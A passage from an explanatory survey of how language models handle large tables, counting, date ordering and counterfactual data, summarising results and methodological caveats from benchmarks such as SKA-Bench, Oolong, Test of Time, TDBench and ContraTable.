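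Park and colleagues tested GPT-5 inside two existing systems. HProPro runs a program that the model writes, while in ODYSSEY the model follows links between cells and passages. Given the right tables and passages, the systems reached average F1 scores of 40.4 and 35.6, compared with about 70 on HybridQA. In both systems, F1 fell by about a quarter when questions went from one condition to three parallel ones, and by about half when they went from a one-step chain to a three-step chain. Chains seem harder even when the number of sub-questions is the same, presumably because the intermediate answers never appear in the question.

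The scores only partly support the paper's further conclusion that models struggle with grouping, ordering and aggregation. HProPro dropped to 27.1 on questions with grouping and 21.4 on those with ordering, but ODYSSEY scored 35.4 on grouping, almost exactly its overall average. Aggregation was ODYSSEY's weakest operation, at 28.4, but HProPro scored 37.2 on it. The need to combine tables with text made the largest difference. HProPro scored 45.2 on questions about tables alone and 16.3 on those that also needed text. All these scores come from GPT-5 inside systems designed for much smaller tables, and they may understate what the model could do if it were free to write and correct its own code.

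Questions can need many steps even when the table is small. TableBench, a 2025 benchmark, has tables of about 17 rows and 7 columns, but its questions take 6.3 reasoning steps on average. *Efficient Table QA via TableGrid Navigation and Progressive Inference Prompting* (Maurya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models of up to 8 billion parameters on TableBench. The best of them, Qwen3-8B, scored 79.2% on fact checking and 55.9% on numerical reasoning with a plain prompt. A prompt that made it plan, calculate and check raised these scores to 85.4% and 64.5%, but hardly narrowed the gap between the two tasks. The strongest current models seem to have no published TableBench scores.

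### Irrelevant rows

A larger table adds rows that are irrelevant to the question. SKA-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, isolates the effect of these rows. Human experts marked the rows needed to answer each of its 295 table questions, an average of 3.4 per question. Because the original tables were short, the researchers had two language models invent extra rows that leave the answers unchanged, then asked the same questions with 1,000 to 24,000 tokens of data. The largest versions of the tables have about 960 rows.

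GPT-4o's F1 fell from 51.4 on the smallest tables to 38.2 on the largest, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell by more than half, from 27.6 to 13.1. DeepSeek-R1, an early 2025 model that reasons at length before it answers, fell only from 62.0 to 58.2.

The position of the relevant rows also affected scores. With about 130 rows in the table, GPT-4o scored 45.6 when the needed rows came first, 43.3 when they came last and 40.5 when they were scattered. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher but showed the same pattern (67.1, 64.4 and 61.6). When the needed rows were missing, both models still answered more than a quarter of the table questions instead of declining.

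DeepSeek-R1's steadiness is encouraging, but SKA-Bench tests search. The experts removed or rewrote any question that required a calculation over the whole table, so a model only had to find the right three or four of the 960 rows.

### Which operation fails as tables grow

Wang and colleagues, who developed the TableRoute system, also analysed the questions that SKA-Bench leaves out. They had three models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B) answer directly from the full table, then sorted the questions by the most demanding operation each one needs. The table compares accuracy on short tables (up to 2,048 tokens) with accuracy on tables of more than 6,144 tokens.

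| Operation | Short tables | Long tables | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a neighbouring row | 76.3% | 69.1% | −7.2 |
| Reading off a column | 78.5% | 68.7% | −9.8 |
| Sorting | 78.1% | 64.8% | −13.3 |
| Filtering by a condition | 77.9% | 61.0% | −16.9 |
| Picking the top few | 79.3% | 61.2% | −18.1 |
| Aggregating (counts, sums, averages) | 74.7% | 44.9% | −29.8 |
| Arithmetic between values | 88.9% | 52.6% | −36.3 |

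On short tables, the operations were about equally hard, apart from arithmetic, which was easier. On long tables, aggregation and arithmetic were much harder than the other operations. The arithmetic figures come from only 102 examples, compared with 817 for aggregation.

An aggregate can be wrong because the model chose the wrong rows or because it combined the right ones incorrectly. Wang and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers for each table size and recorded the first error in each. On long tables, the model first misunderstood the columns, values or conditions in the question in 31% of failures, miscalculated from the right evidence in 28%, and failed to find the evidence in 26%.

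Counting seems to depend especially on choosing the right rows. When TableRoute gave the models grounded evidence and computed results, accuracy rose by 8.7 points over ordinary step-by-step reasoning on questions about averages, but by only 1.1 points on counting questions. There were just 23 questions about averages and 1,704 about counting. Wang and colleagues attribute Claude's count of 22 singles to its including singles that had appeared on an album, which fits this pattern.

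### Counting in long lists

Counting the items in a short list is nearly a solved problem. *The Position Curse* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models on lists of up to 20 items. The 9-billion-parameter version always gave the right length, and the 2-billion-parameter version did so 78% of the time. Older models can fail on shorter lists. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-32B was right at most a quarter of the time at some odd list lengths. A simple statistical readout of its internal activity recovered the correct number in most cases, so the information was evidently present in the model even when its answer was wrong.

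Long lists are harder, especially if the model has to interpret each item before counting it. The synthetic part of *Oolong* (2025) tests this with questions about whole collections of hundreds or thousands of short records, such as news items or user comments. A question might be how many records belong to a certain category. The table gives the scores by input length in tokens.

| Model | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
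|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 70.6 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 84.5 | 76.1 | 61.2 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 62.8 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 69.8 | 56.8 | 36.6 | 25.1 |

All four models accept inputs longer than 128,000 tokens, so none of them reached its input limit. Gemini 3 Pro improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly by staying accurate on longer inputs. The two scored almost the same on the shortest inputs, but Gemini 3 Pro scored more than twice as high on the longest. On the second part of the benchmark, Oolong-real, where the relevant information is less dense, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 64.7 at 55,000 tokens to 54.1 at 175,000.

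Newer models have probably improved on these scores, but *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that frontier models had not yet saturated the synthetic part of Oolong as of October 2026. Oolong also tests classification as well as counting, so a model that puts a comment in the wrong category will miscount even if it tallies perfectly.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found a similar decline in accuracy on questions about documents. Accuracy on questions that combine information from several documents fell faster with length than the study's other measures. For Qwen3 Coder 480B, it dropped from 93.1% with 32,000 tokens of documents to 60.7% with 200,000.

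### Reading the rows or running a program

These declines are partly arithmetic, because a count requires a correct decision about every row. Suppose a model decides correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent. Its probability of making no errors in *n* rows is then 0.999ⁿ, which is 90% for 100 rows, 37% for 1,000 rows and practically zero for 10,000. Actual counts would be right somewhat more often, because a wrongly included row can offset a wrongly omitted one. The error rate per row probably also rises with table length, since the headers are further from the values and there are more similar rows to confuse.

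A model can make fewer mistakes by writing out each relevant row before adding them up, but the output then grows with the number of rows. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), Qwen3-32B was given 100,000 tokens of text with a single record to count. It was right in 22 of 30 attempts when it answered immediately, but in only 14 when it reasoned first. In 12 of the reasoning attempts, it used up its limit of 4,096 output tokens, mostly by repeating itself. With a setting that lets the model handle longer inputs, reasoning gave better average results at every length.

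A database query avoids both problems. `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM bridges WHERE opened < 1975` is the same length for four bridges or four million, and the computer applies the same condition to every row. The model only has to write the query correctly. If it chooses the wrong column, the answer will be wrong at any table size, but a larger table doesn't by itself make that mistake more likely.

The TableRoute paper compares the approaches by using one method for all questions. The figures are averages over the same three models from 2024. "Reduced table" means the model first cuts the table down to the relevant rows and columns, then answers from those.

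| Method | WikiTableQuestions (mostly short) | WTQ-L (mostly long) | BirdQA (mostly too long to read) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 75.2% | 41.0% | Not possible |
| Reduced table | 73.8% | 61.3% | Not reported |
| Program-based answering | 64.6% | 59.5% | 70.4% |

Direct answering did best on short tables and lost 34 points on long ones, while program-based answering lost five. Program-based answering scored higher on BirdQA, but the questions there are different and the data come from proper databases, so the score doesn't show that huge tables are easier. Wikipedia tables suit programs less well because a cell may combine a number with a unit or a note.

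Using programs changes the kinds of errors models make more than it eliminates errors. Among the failures on tables too long to read, 52% began when the model misread what the question referred to, and 41% began with a faulty program or a badly reduced table.

### Tables of 100,000 rows and more

When a table is too large for the input, a model that answers by reading it can see only some of the rows. *TableRouter* (Bolourani, Lin and colleagues, 2026; a separate project, despite the name) gives the example of a table of 48,213 car listings and a question about the average price of Toyotas made after 2015. The table has 1,284 such cars, and a short extract can hold only a fraction of them, so an average taken from the extract is only an estimate, even if every row in it is relevant.

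In their system, ordinary software with fixed rules extracts the conditions from the question, computes counts, sums and averages over the full table, and passes the results to the model. For lookups, it passes on the most relevant rows instead. The model writes no code, so this isn't fully program-based answering. The researchers tested the system with three small models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On tables with more than 100,000 rows, the models scored 51.4%, 47.2% and 61.1%. With the best of the methods that only selected or compressed rows, they scored 33.3%, 26.4% and 29.2%.

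For a further test, the researchers set aside 299 questions on tables of 10,000 to 187,000 rows until their method was final. Qwen2.5-7B answered 9.0% correctly when it received as much of the table as would fit in its input. With TableRouter it answered 35.8% correctly, a large improvement that still left nearly two-thirds of the answers wrong.

Bolourani and colleagues also tested whether access to the rows was the obstacle. For 45 questions, nearly all of them counts, they gave the models exactly the rows that determine the answer. Qwen2.5-7B got 40% right from the rows alone and 80% when computed statistics were added. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 37.8% to 71.1%. The rise is unsurprising, since the statistics could include the answer itself, but it is surprising that Qwen2.5-7B still missed one question in five. The newer Qwen3.5-9B reached 86.7% from the rows alone and 93.3% with the statistics,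 so even small models have become better at using complete evidence.

*CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) goes well beyond these sizes, with 53,368 claims about 80 real databases. On average, the database behind a claim has 11 tables and 4.6 million records, or about 110 million tokens as text. That is too much even for models that accept one or two million tokens, so a system has to run programs to check the claims.

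The researchers started from an existing collection of questions with expert-written SQL queries. They kept the queries that involve ordering, aggregation, calculations across groups of rows, or at least three tables, and discarded simple lookups. GPT-5 turned each question and its computed answer into claims that the data support, contradict or leave open. Three models from other companies then reviewed the claims, and the researchers removed any claim that at least one model objected to, which cut the set by about 14%. The remaining claims may still contain errors. In the paper's example, the question is about enrollment in grades 1 to 12, but the claim labeled as supported is about K–12 enrollment, which includes kindergarten.

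More than half of the 30 models tested had an accuracy below 55%. Always choosing "not enough information" would be right for 45% of the full set, so many of the models did little better than a strategy that ignores the data. The open models tested all had fewer than 70 billion parameters, and the overall result doesn't describe the strongest models. It does show that being able to run a program isn't enough, because the model still has to find the right tables among eleven, join them properly and recognize when they don't contain the answer.

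### Photographs and screenshots

All of these tests supply the table as text or as a database. *WildTableBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 402 screenshots, scans and photographs of tables collected from forums and websites, including train timetables, budgets and nutrition labels. Annotators wrote or checked 928 questions about them. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of 21 models, at 67.9%. No other model reached 50%. Kimi K2.5 scored 49.9%, GPT-5.2 46.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 45.7%.

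A wrong answer about an image can come from misreading it or from reasoning badly about what it contains. Some of the questions need hardly any reasoning, which helps to distinguish the two causes.

| Question | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy out a row or column | 66.7% | 43.3% |
| Give the value at a cell address, such as E5 | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| Calculate a result under several conditions | 66.4% | 49.0% |
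| Any question that needs one cell | 83.7% | 65.1% |
| Any question that needs more than 30 cells | 57.3% | 41.3% |

Models did no better at copying than at multi-step calculation. The comparison somewhat understates their copying ability, because a copied column counts as wrong if a single cell is wrong. But GPT-5.2 also failed on a third of the questions that needed only one cell, where reasoning can hardly be the main difficulty. Huang and colleagues sorted the errors of several models by cause. For nearly all of the models, most errors came from looking in the wrong place or misreading the content, rather than from reasoning or misunderstanding the question. In a separate test with 50 spreadsheet images, models generally read cells near the top left best and did worse further down and to the right.

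Reasoning still matters to some extent. Switching it on raised Kimi K2.5's score by 15.4 points, although some of that gain may come from searching the image more carefully. Questions about colour also separate perception from later steps such as counting. Kimi K2.5 named colours or their meaning correctly in 66.7% of cases, but counted the cells or records of a given colour correctly in only 27.5%. A cleaner test would give the models the same tables as text and compare the scores.

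The absolute scores should be read with some caution. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, including its own, and agreed with human graders about 96% of the time. On the true-or-false questions, GPT-4o scored 23.9%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Weak visual perception alone can't explain a score that low. The model may often have given no verdict, or the grader may have rejected correct verdicts that were based on wrong figures.

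## Generated tests of dates, order and duration

SPARTA got its reference answers by running database queries, an approach that suits timelines especially well. If every entry has a start and an end, a short program can compute the answer to any question about order, overlap, duration or count. It can also turn one set of dates into hundreds of questions.

Suppose Norwick, the town in the bridge record, had three mayors, Ash (1950–1958), Beck (1958–1963) and Cole (1963–1975), and a town clerk called Dunn (1955–1970). Sorting by start date shows that Beck came right before Cole, and subtraction gives Beck five years in office. Two periods overlap if each starts before the other ends:

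start(A) < end(B) and start(B) < end(A)

By this rule Dunn worked with all three mayors, which also answers a counting question. The designer of the test only has to settle borderline cases. (Asked how many mayors served between 1958 and 1962, some people would count Ash and others wouldn't.)

The designer also decides whether the prompt contains the dates or only the names of the events. Without the dates the question is closed-book, and a wrong answer may just reflect a gap in the model's memory.

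### Test of Time

*Test of Time* (Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) gives models dated facts about invented people. The paper shows why with a list of Chelsea football coaches and their dates. Asked who came before Pochettino, Google's Gemini Advanced correctly named Lampard, who had returned for a few weeks in 2023. When the researchers replaced the names with E1 to E5, the model overlooked Lampard's second stint and gave the wrong coach. It had probably recalled the first answer from memory instead of working it out from the list.

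To build the main part of the test, a program generates a random network of 5 to 30 entities with names such as E69. It labels each link with one to three relations, such as R17, and gives each relation a start and an end year. This produces a list of facts like "E22 was the R17 of E69 from 1930 to 1934". The program then picks one of eight question types and keeps sampling until it finds facts that allow a proper question of that type. The test has 2,800 questions, ten for each combination of seven kinds of network, eight question types and five ways of ordering the facts.

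The scores below are now history, since they come from models of 2023 and 2024.

| Question | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did this relation start or end? | 90.3% | 89.4% | 93.1% |
| How long did it last? | 41.4% | 80.0% | 84.6% |
| Who held the role in a given year? | 47.1% | 65.4% | 72.3% |
| Who held it when another event began? | 50.0% | 67.1% | 71.4% |
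| Who was first or last? | 68.6% | 67.7% | 68.6% |
| How many held it in a given period? | 29.7% | 61.4% | 59.1% |
| Who came immediately before or after? | 53.1% | 55.4% | 52.9% |
| List all holders in order | 24.0% | 28.3% | 36.3% |

Copying out a date was easy. Checking whether 1932 falls between 1930 and 1934 was noticeably harder, although it also takes only one fact. Listing everyone in order was hardest, partly because answers left entities out. GPT-4 Turbo named too few about half of the time.

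Accuracy also depended heavily on the kind of network. GPT-4 Turbo scored 92% on networks copied from Wikidata (the free database that accompanies Wikipedia) with the names removed, but 40% on networks in which every entity is linked to every other. The number of facts listed seems to explain most of the differences. Across the seven kinds of network, Claude's scores fell steadily as the number of facts rose, from 69% with about 25 facts to 34% with about 620, and each of the other two models had only one pair of network types out of order. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that structure matters as well as size. As an exception to the effect of size, they cite scale-free networks, which they describe as having fewer facts than star-shaped ones but better scores. Their own tables show that scale-free networks had more facts and lower scores.

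The order of the facts also affected the scores, as in StructFact's shuffling experiment. In "E22 was the R17 of E69", the target is E69.

| Order of the facts | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.7% | 60.7% | 63.0% |
| By start date, then relation | 47.7% | 60.5% | 64.6% |
| By start date, then target | 49.1% | 61.6% | 65.2% |
| By relation, then start date | 54.3% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
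| By target, then start date | 73.6% | 62.6% | 75.0% |

Putting the whole list in chronological order hardly helped, although the researchers recommend arranging facts to match the flow of time. Claude and Gemini improved most when all the facts about one target were grouped together, probably because a question usually concerns one target. SKA-Bench found a similar effect of grouping when it scattered the relevant rows of a table.

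A smaller part of the benchmark tests date arithmetic. Fifteen annotators proposed everyday problems, and the researchers turned each into a small program that picks new dates and computes the answer, for a total of 1,850 questions. The three models scored 74% to 90% on time zones but only 13.5% to 16% on durations. In one duration problem, Stella was born on December 16, 1999 and William on October 3, 2000, and the model must work out Stella's age in days when William was 400 days old. The birthdays are 292 days apart, so the answer is 692. Leaving out February 29, 2000 gives 691, and being off by exactly one day was the most common error on such questions.

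Fatemi and colleagues meant the two parts of Test of Time to measure separate skills, the logic of time and its arithmetic. Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* by training six small models on each part, and on the corresponding parts of TRAM, a multiple-choice benchmark. Accuracy on the part used for training rose by 6.8 to 23.1 percentage points. On the corresponding part of the other benchmark it changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points, so what the models learned was mostly specific to one dataset. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate the demands of each question, and it found substantial quantitative demands in 679 questions in the "logic" part but only 41 in the "arithmetic" part, partly because the logic part includes counts and durations.

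The experiment used models of up to 12 billion parameters, apart from one exploratory run with a larger model that showed slightly more transfer. It doesn't provide new Test of Time scores for the strongest models, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model with a high score on one date test can handle dates in general.

### Thirteen relations between two periods

The computer scientist James Allen showed in the 1980s that any two periods stand in exactly one of thirteen relations. They can be equal, or one can come before the other, meet it (end just as the other starts), overlap it, start with it, finish with it or lie within it. Each of the last six has a reverse, in which the two periods swap roles, making thirteen in all. Ash's term meets Beck's and overlaps Dunn's, and Beck's lies within Dunn's. A program can find the relation by comparing the start and end dates of the two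 periods.

*ChronoSense* (Islakoglu and Kalo, 2025) covers all thirteen of Allen's relations between time intervals. Each prompt for these relations contains the names and years of two real events from Wikidata and a true-or-false question, such as whether the fourth cholera pandemic (1863–1875) came before the Second World War (1939–1945) without overlapping it. Three further tasks test arithmetic. Each of the 16 tasks has 500 test questions, and the correct answer to half of them is "true".

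GPT-4o did best of seven models, with 87% on the thirteen relations, and 95% after seeing three solved examples. It was weakest on "equals", at 69%. On arithmetic it scored only 55% when it answered at once, but 99% when told to think step by step. The same instruction lowered its score on the relations to 65%, possibly because the researchers cut off long replies. Several small models scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, mostly because they didn't reply with "true" or "false".

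Islakoglu and Kalo also replaced the names of the events with "Event A" and "Event B", keeping the dates. Four of the seven models got worse, including GPT-4o, whose score fell from 87% to 78%. The researchers suggest that models partly rely on memorized facts about the events. That fits the Chelsea example, but scores may also have fallen because "Event A" and "Event B" are easier to mix up than a pandemic and a war.

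### Right answers with wrong dates

A model can name the right person and still give the wrong dates. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TDBench, which checks both the name and the dates to catch this error.

TDBench starts from a database in which each row has a start and an end date. The owner of the database specifies which columns determine the value of another at any moment. For example, a country and a role determine a name, because Brazil has only one president at a time. A program then writes a query with one of Allen's thirteen relations as a condition, the database returns the answer, and GPT-4o translates the query into English. One question asks for the president of Brazil whose term ended exactly four months before May 1, 2019. The answer is Michel Temer, and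 the explanation should include the date his term ended, January 1, 2019. The researchers generated 6,177 questions from Wikipedia data and 1,704 from other sources, such as records of carbon taxes and marriage laws.

The benchmark has versions with and without database rows in the prompt. One set of questions asks about current facts, such as who holds an office now, to see how up to date a model's knowledge is. On the Wikipedia data, eight models answered correctly 56.9% of the time on average, but gave both the right answer and the right date only 35.2% of the time. On marriage laws, the average dropped from 83.5% to 40.7% when the date also had to be right.

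Models still made errors when the prompt supplied the rows. On questions with a single answer, GPT-4o gave the right answer in 67.8% of cases and the right answer with the right dates in 43.7%. The older GPT-4 did slightly better on the stricter measure, at 49.9%. A date in an explanation that contradicts a row in the prompt is a hallucination, but a test that checks only the answer would miss it. The stricter measure is inexact because a response that gives no date presumably fails too, and the model that judged the dates was right about 91% of the time. GPT-4o's translations of the queries were about as accurate as the judge.

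Some of the questions have no answer, such as which US president left office exactly half a year before January 20, 2001. The correct reply is "nobody" rather than "not enough information", because a complete database is enough to establish that no president did. One model answered "Bill Clinton", whose term ended on January 20, 2001. When given database rows, GPT-4o answered 62.4% of such questions correctly and Mixtral 8x7B only 7.8%.

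Models did best on the relation "equal" in TDBench, but GPT-4o did worst on it in ChronoSense. The two benchmarks use the label for different tasks. In TDBench it typically produces a phrase like "in 2025", while in ChronoSense the model must check that two events share both their first and last years. TDBench's models had most trouble with "contain" and "overlap", which also require checking both ends of a period.

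### Records that change over the years

Many real records exist in several versions, each correct for its own date. *TRANSIENT TABLES* (Shankarampeta, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) uses old versions of Wikipedia fact boxes about cricket teams, golfers, countries and other subjects. The dataset has 3,971 questions about 1,238 subjects, with about 11 dated tables per subject. To find out how many Test matches India played between 2020 and 2023, a reader has to find the running totals in two tables and subtract. The researchers wrote question templates by hand, and software filled them in.

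Varying the number of tables in the prompt shows how much of the difficulty comes from finding the right ones. The scores are for GPT-4o with a plain prompt.

| Tables in the prompt | F1 |
|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | 19.4 |
| One table | 31.9 |
| The latest table | 35.2 |
| The whole timeline | 46.1 |
| Only the relevant tables | 56.9 |

Finding the right tables accounts for about 11 points. A much larger gap remains between people, who reached an F1 of 93, and GPT-4o, whose best result was 65. GPT-4o got that result by selecting tables, extracting values and then reasoning step by step. Part of the gain from this method may come from a shorter timeline, because the longer prompt left room for only seven tables instead of twelve.

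Shankarampeta and colleagues designed the questions so that a model must combine at least two tables or pick the right one. But after training on 1,000 of the questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 67 with the whole timeline and a plain prompt, and 76 with only the latest table, which casts some doubt on whether the design worked. The model may have learned which answers the templates usually produce. If so, its higher scores after training are weak evidence of how well it handles time.

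*TIME* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) also gives the model evidence, but mostly as prose. Its 38,522 question-answer pairs cover eleven tasks, from finding a date to sorting events and reasoning about what would follow if a date were different. The researchers arranged facts from Wikidata, news articles and long conversations into timelines and used these to generate questions. The model sees only a passage, a few retrieved articles or the conversation, so it has to rebuild the timeline itself.

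On a hand-checked sample based on Wikidata, OpenAI's o3-mini put two events in the right order 93% of the time but sorted only 33% of whole timelines correctly. GPT-4o scored 90% on pairs and 20% on whole timelines. In the news part, where each timeline has three events, neither model sorted more than 28% correctly. Random guessing would get 17% right, since three events have six possible orders. Each of these percentages is based on about 30 timelines, and for news the retrieved articles may not have contained all the dates.

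### Scoring a sorted list

Wei and colleagues scored the sorting task by exact match, so a list with one mistake gets the same score as a randomly ordered one. Rank correlation gives partial credit for a list that is mostly in order.

Suppose the bridge record grows to ten bridges, A to J in order of opening, and a model sorts them like this:

A, B, D, E, F, C, G, H, I, J

Only C is misplaced, three positions too late, but D, E and F have each moved up by one. The exact-order score is 0. Spearman's ρ uses the distance *d* between each item's true and predicted positions:

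ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here Σd² is 3² + 1² + 1² + 1² = 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/990 = 0.93. Kendall's τ compares pairs. Ten items form 45 pairs, of which three are the wrong way round (C with D, E and F):

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs = (42 − 3)/45 = 0.87

Both measures equal 1 for a perfect order and average about 0 for random ones. The same slip lowers them less in a longer list. In a list of 100 bridges, it would give a ρ of 0.9999, but the exact-order score would still be 0.

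### Sorting events from memory

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, used all three measures. Their prompts name events without giving dates. To separate failures of ordering from ignorance of the dates, they first asked GPT-4.1 for the year of each event and removed every event it got wrong. They kept 100 events, one for each year of the twentieth century, and had the model sort 20 random selections of each length.

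(*Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles* (2026) takes the opposite approach and uses facts that are easy to find on the web but that a small model could barely answer from memory.)

| Events | Lists in exactly the right order | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0% | 0.96 | 0.87 |
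| 50 | 0% | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0% | 0.79 | 0.66 |

A constant rate of small errors would produce much the same fall in the second column, as it would with counting rows. If the model put each neighbouring pair in the right order 82% of the time, independently, it would sort five events correctly in 45% of cases, ten in 17% and twenty in 2%. The model did not obviously get worse at ordering up to 20 events, but it did beyond that. A τ of 0.87 means that about 94% of all pairs are in the right order, and a τ of 0.66 means 83%. Longer selections from a single century also put the events closer together, which makes them harder to separate.

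Which measure matters depends on the use. A ρ of 0.96 is good enough for someone who wants a rough picture of the century, but not for a lawyer who needs to know whether a warning came before an accident.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 43 US presidents, leaving out Cleveland and Trump because their terms were not consecutive. This time GPT-4.1 also changed the contents of the list, omitting at least one name in 42 of 200 trials and adding presidents who were not in the prompt in 64 trials. When the prompt contained all 43, the model added names in 95% of trials, presumably Cleveland and Trump, since every added name was a president. The model seems to have reproduced the familiar sequence instead of sorting the list it was given. The rank correlation for these trials was still 1.000 because the researchers removed omitted and added names before calculating it.

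### Dating two events but failing to order them

Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) found in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* that models that know the years of two events can't always tell which came first. They took events from Wikipedia's pages about individual years between 1750 and 2023, and asked six models either for the date of an event or whether one event came before another. The prompts contained no dates.

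| Model | Right year | Right order, same year | Right order, 10 years apart | Right order, 100 years apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77.0% | 53.5% | 70.1% | 86.6% |
| Command R+ | 75.5% | 52.8% | 57.8% | 70.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8% | 49.9% | 51.6% | 49.8% |

Llama is the clearest case. If it had ordered events by its own dates whenever both were right, and guessed at random otherwise, it would have ordered about 64% of the pairs correctly. It stayed at 50%, even for events a century apart. The same calculation gives about 78% for Command R+, which scored lower than that at every distance. GPT-4 beat its estimate for events 100 years apart, but it should have scored close to 100% on them, because dating errors are rarely that large.

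Wallat and colleagues did not check whether a model could date the events it had to order, and a model that always answers "yes" would also score about 50%. The other three models each have exactly the same score at distances of 1, 10 and 100 years (81.1% for Qwen 2.5, for example) and a different one at 5 and 30, which looks like a copying error. In the sorting study, GPT-4.1 could date every event and ordered all 20 pairs correctly. The sample is small, but it suggests that the failure occurred at least partly because the models were older or couldn't date the events.

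In another test, the researchers deleted the year from questions that mentioned one, such as a question about Ankara's official aid bill in 1997. The models still correctly answered more than half of the questions they had got right with the year included, so a correct answer to a question with a date in it often doesn't show that the model used the date.

### The effect of reasoning before answering

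Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman also asked models that can reason at length before answering to put the presidents in order. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking put every list, from 2 names to 43, in exactly the right order and practically stopped omitting and adding names. GPT-5 at medium and high reasoning effort also ordered every list correctly. Without extended thinking, Claude did no better than GPT-4.1, and GPT-5 at minimal effort likewise got worse as the lists grew longer. The reasoning evidently made the difference, since each model had the same memorized facts at every setting.

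The improvement was just as large when the model had to pick out the presidents born in Ohio or Virginia before sorting them. GPT-4.1 never selected the right 15 names in 100 attempts. Claude did so twice without extended thinking and 98 times with it, and GPT-5 at medium effort did so every time.

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman suggest that the hidden reasoning works as a scratchpad. In the one reasoning trace they describe, Claude wrote out the terms of office and marked the presidents who were not on the list before answering. It could then work from a written timeline rather than from memory alone. Writing out a timeline is easier for presidents than for most subjects, because their order is among the most familiar sequences in American history. The researchers did not test the reasoning models on the 100 twentieth-century events.

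## Changing the table: conflicting, reordered and damaged data

In the tests with football coaches and US presidents, models sometimes recited a familiar list instead of using the one in the prompt. Researchers can detect this by changing the data and keeping the question the same. For example, if a table gives Lyon as the capital of France, a model that reads the table will answer "Lyon", while one that relies on memory will answer "Paris". If the table is correct, both will answer "Paris", and researchers can't tell which model used the table.

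A counterfactual table is one in which researchers have replaced true facts with false but consistent ones. The usual measure is the counterfactual gap:

counterfactual gap = accuracy on the original table − accuracy on the counterfactual table

Other changes should not affect the answer. For example, researchers shuffle the rows, or damage the table in a way a careful person could undo, and check whether the model still gives the same answer.

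The original and changed versions have to be equally hard, or the gap between their scores will partly measure difficulty. *MemoReason* (2026) criticizes some earlier tests for comparing an invented dataset with an unrelated factual one, and others for rewriting whole passages, which can move the evidence or change the steps needed to reach the answer. Tables make this problem easier to avoid, because a researcher can change one cell and leave the rest alone.

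### A football database with false facts

*The Table Says Otherwise* (Wang and Liu, 2026) introduces ContraTable, a test based on data from the football website Transfermarkt. Wang and Liu made a second copy of the database and changed facts that a model is likely to know, such as countries' capitals and continents, clubs' leagues and stadiums, and players' citizenship, height and date of birth.

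The researchers took care to keep the false copy consistent. They exchanged names and other categorical values one for one, so every new value was valid, and changed linked fields, such as a country's name and its code, together. They altered dates and heights only slightly, and left transfers, match events and the identifiers that connect the tables unchanged. A program could therefore follow the same path through both copies and compute a reference answer for each.

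GPT-5.5 drafted the question templates and the researchers revised them. Each of the 214 templates produced one question per copy, at one of three levels:

- **Lookup (61 pairs):** the model reads one row of one table, sometimes with a simple calculation such as a player's age.
- **Joins (79 pairs):** the model follows links between tables, for example from a player to the player's country.
- **Temporal reasoning (74 pairs):** the model must first work out which rows matter, for example by finding the latest transfer before a given date.

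The table gives accuracy on the original and then the counterfactual database for five of the ten models.

| Level | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-E4B | Llama 3.1 8B (instruction-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 98.36% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 98.36% → 96.72% | 96.72% → 98.36% | 88.52% → 68.85% |
| Joins | 94.94% → 88.61% | 94.94% → 84.81% | 89.87% → 69.62% | 92.41% → 72.15% | 78.48% → 35.44% |
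| Temporal reasoning | 94.59% → 89.19% | 77.03% → 58.11% | 66.22% → 55.41% | 59.46% → 44.59% | 40.54% → 31.08% |

GPT-5.4-Mini's counterfactual gap rises from 0 points on lookup to 10.13 on joins and 18.92 on temporal reasoning. Wang and Liu conclude that models fall back on familiar knowledge more often as the reasoning gets harder.

The results support only half of this. The gap grew from lookup to joins for seven of the ten models, and the other three answered so few of the original join questions correctly that their scores could not fall far. But the gap shrank from joins to temporal reasoning for seven models. The researchers suggest that weaker models' scores had less room to fall on the hardest level. That can't explain the result for Gemini, which scored 94.59% on the original temporal questions and still had a slightly smaller gap there than on joins. Another possible reason is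 that temporal questions often depend on transfer and match records, which the researchers had left unchanged.

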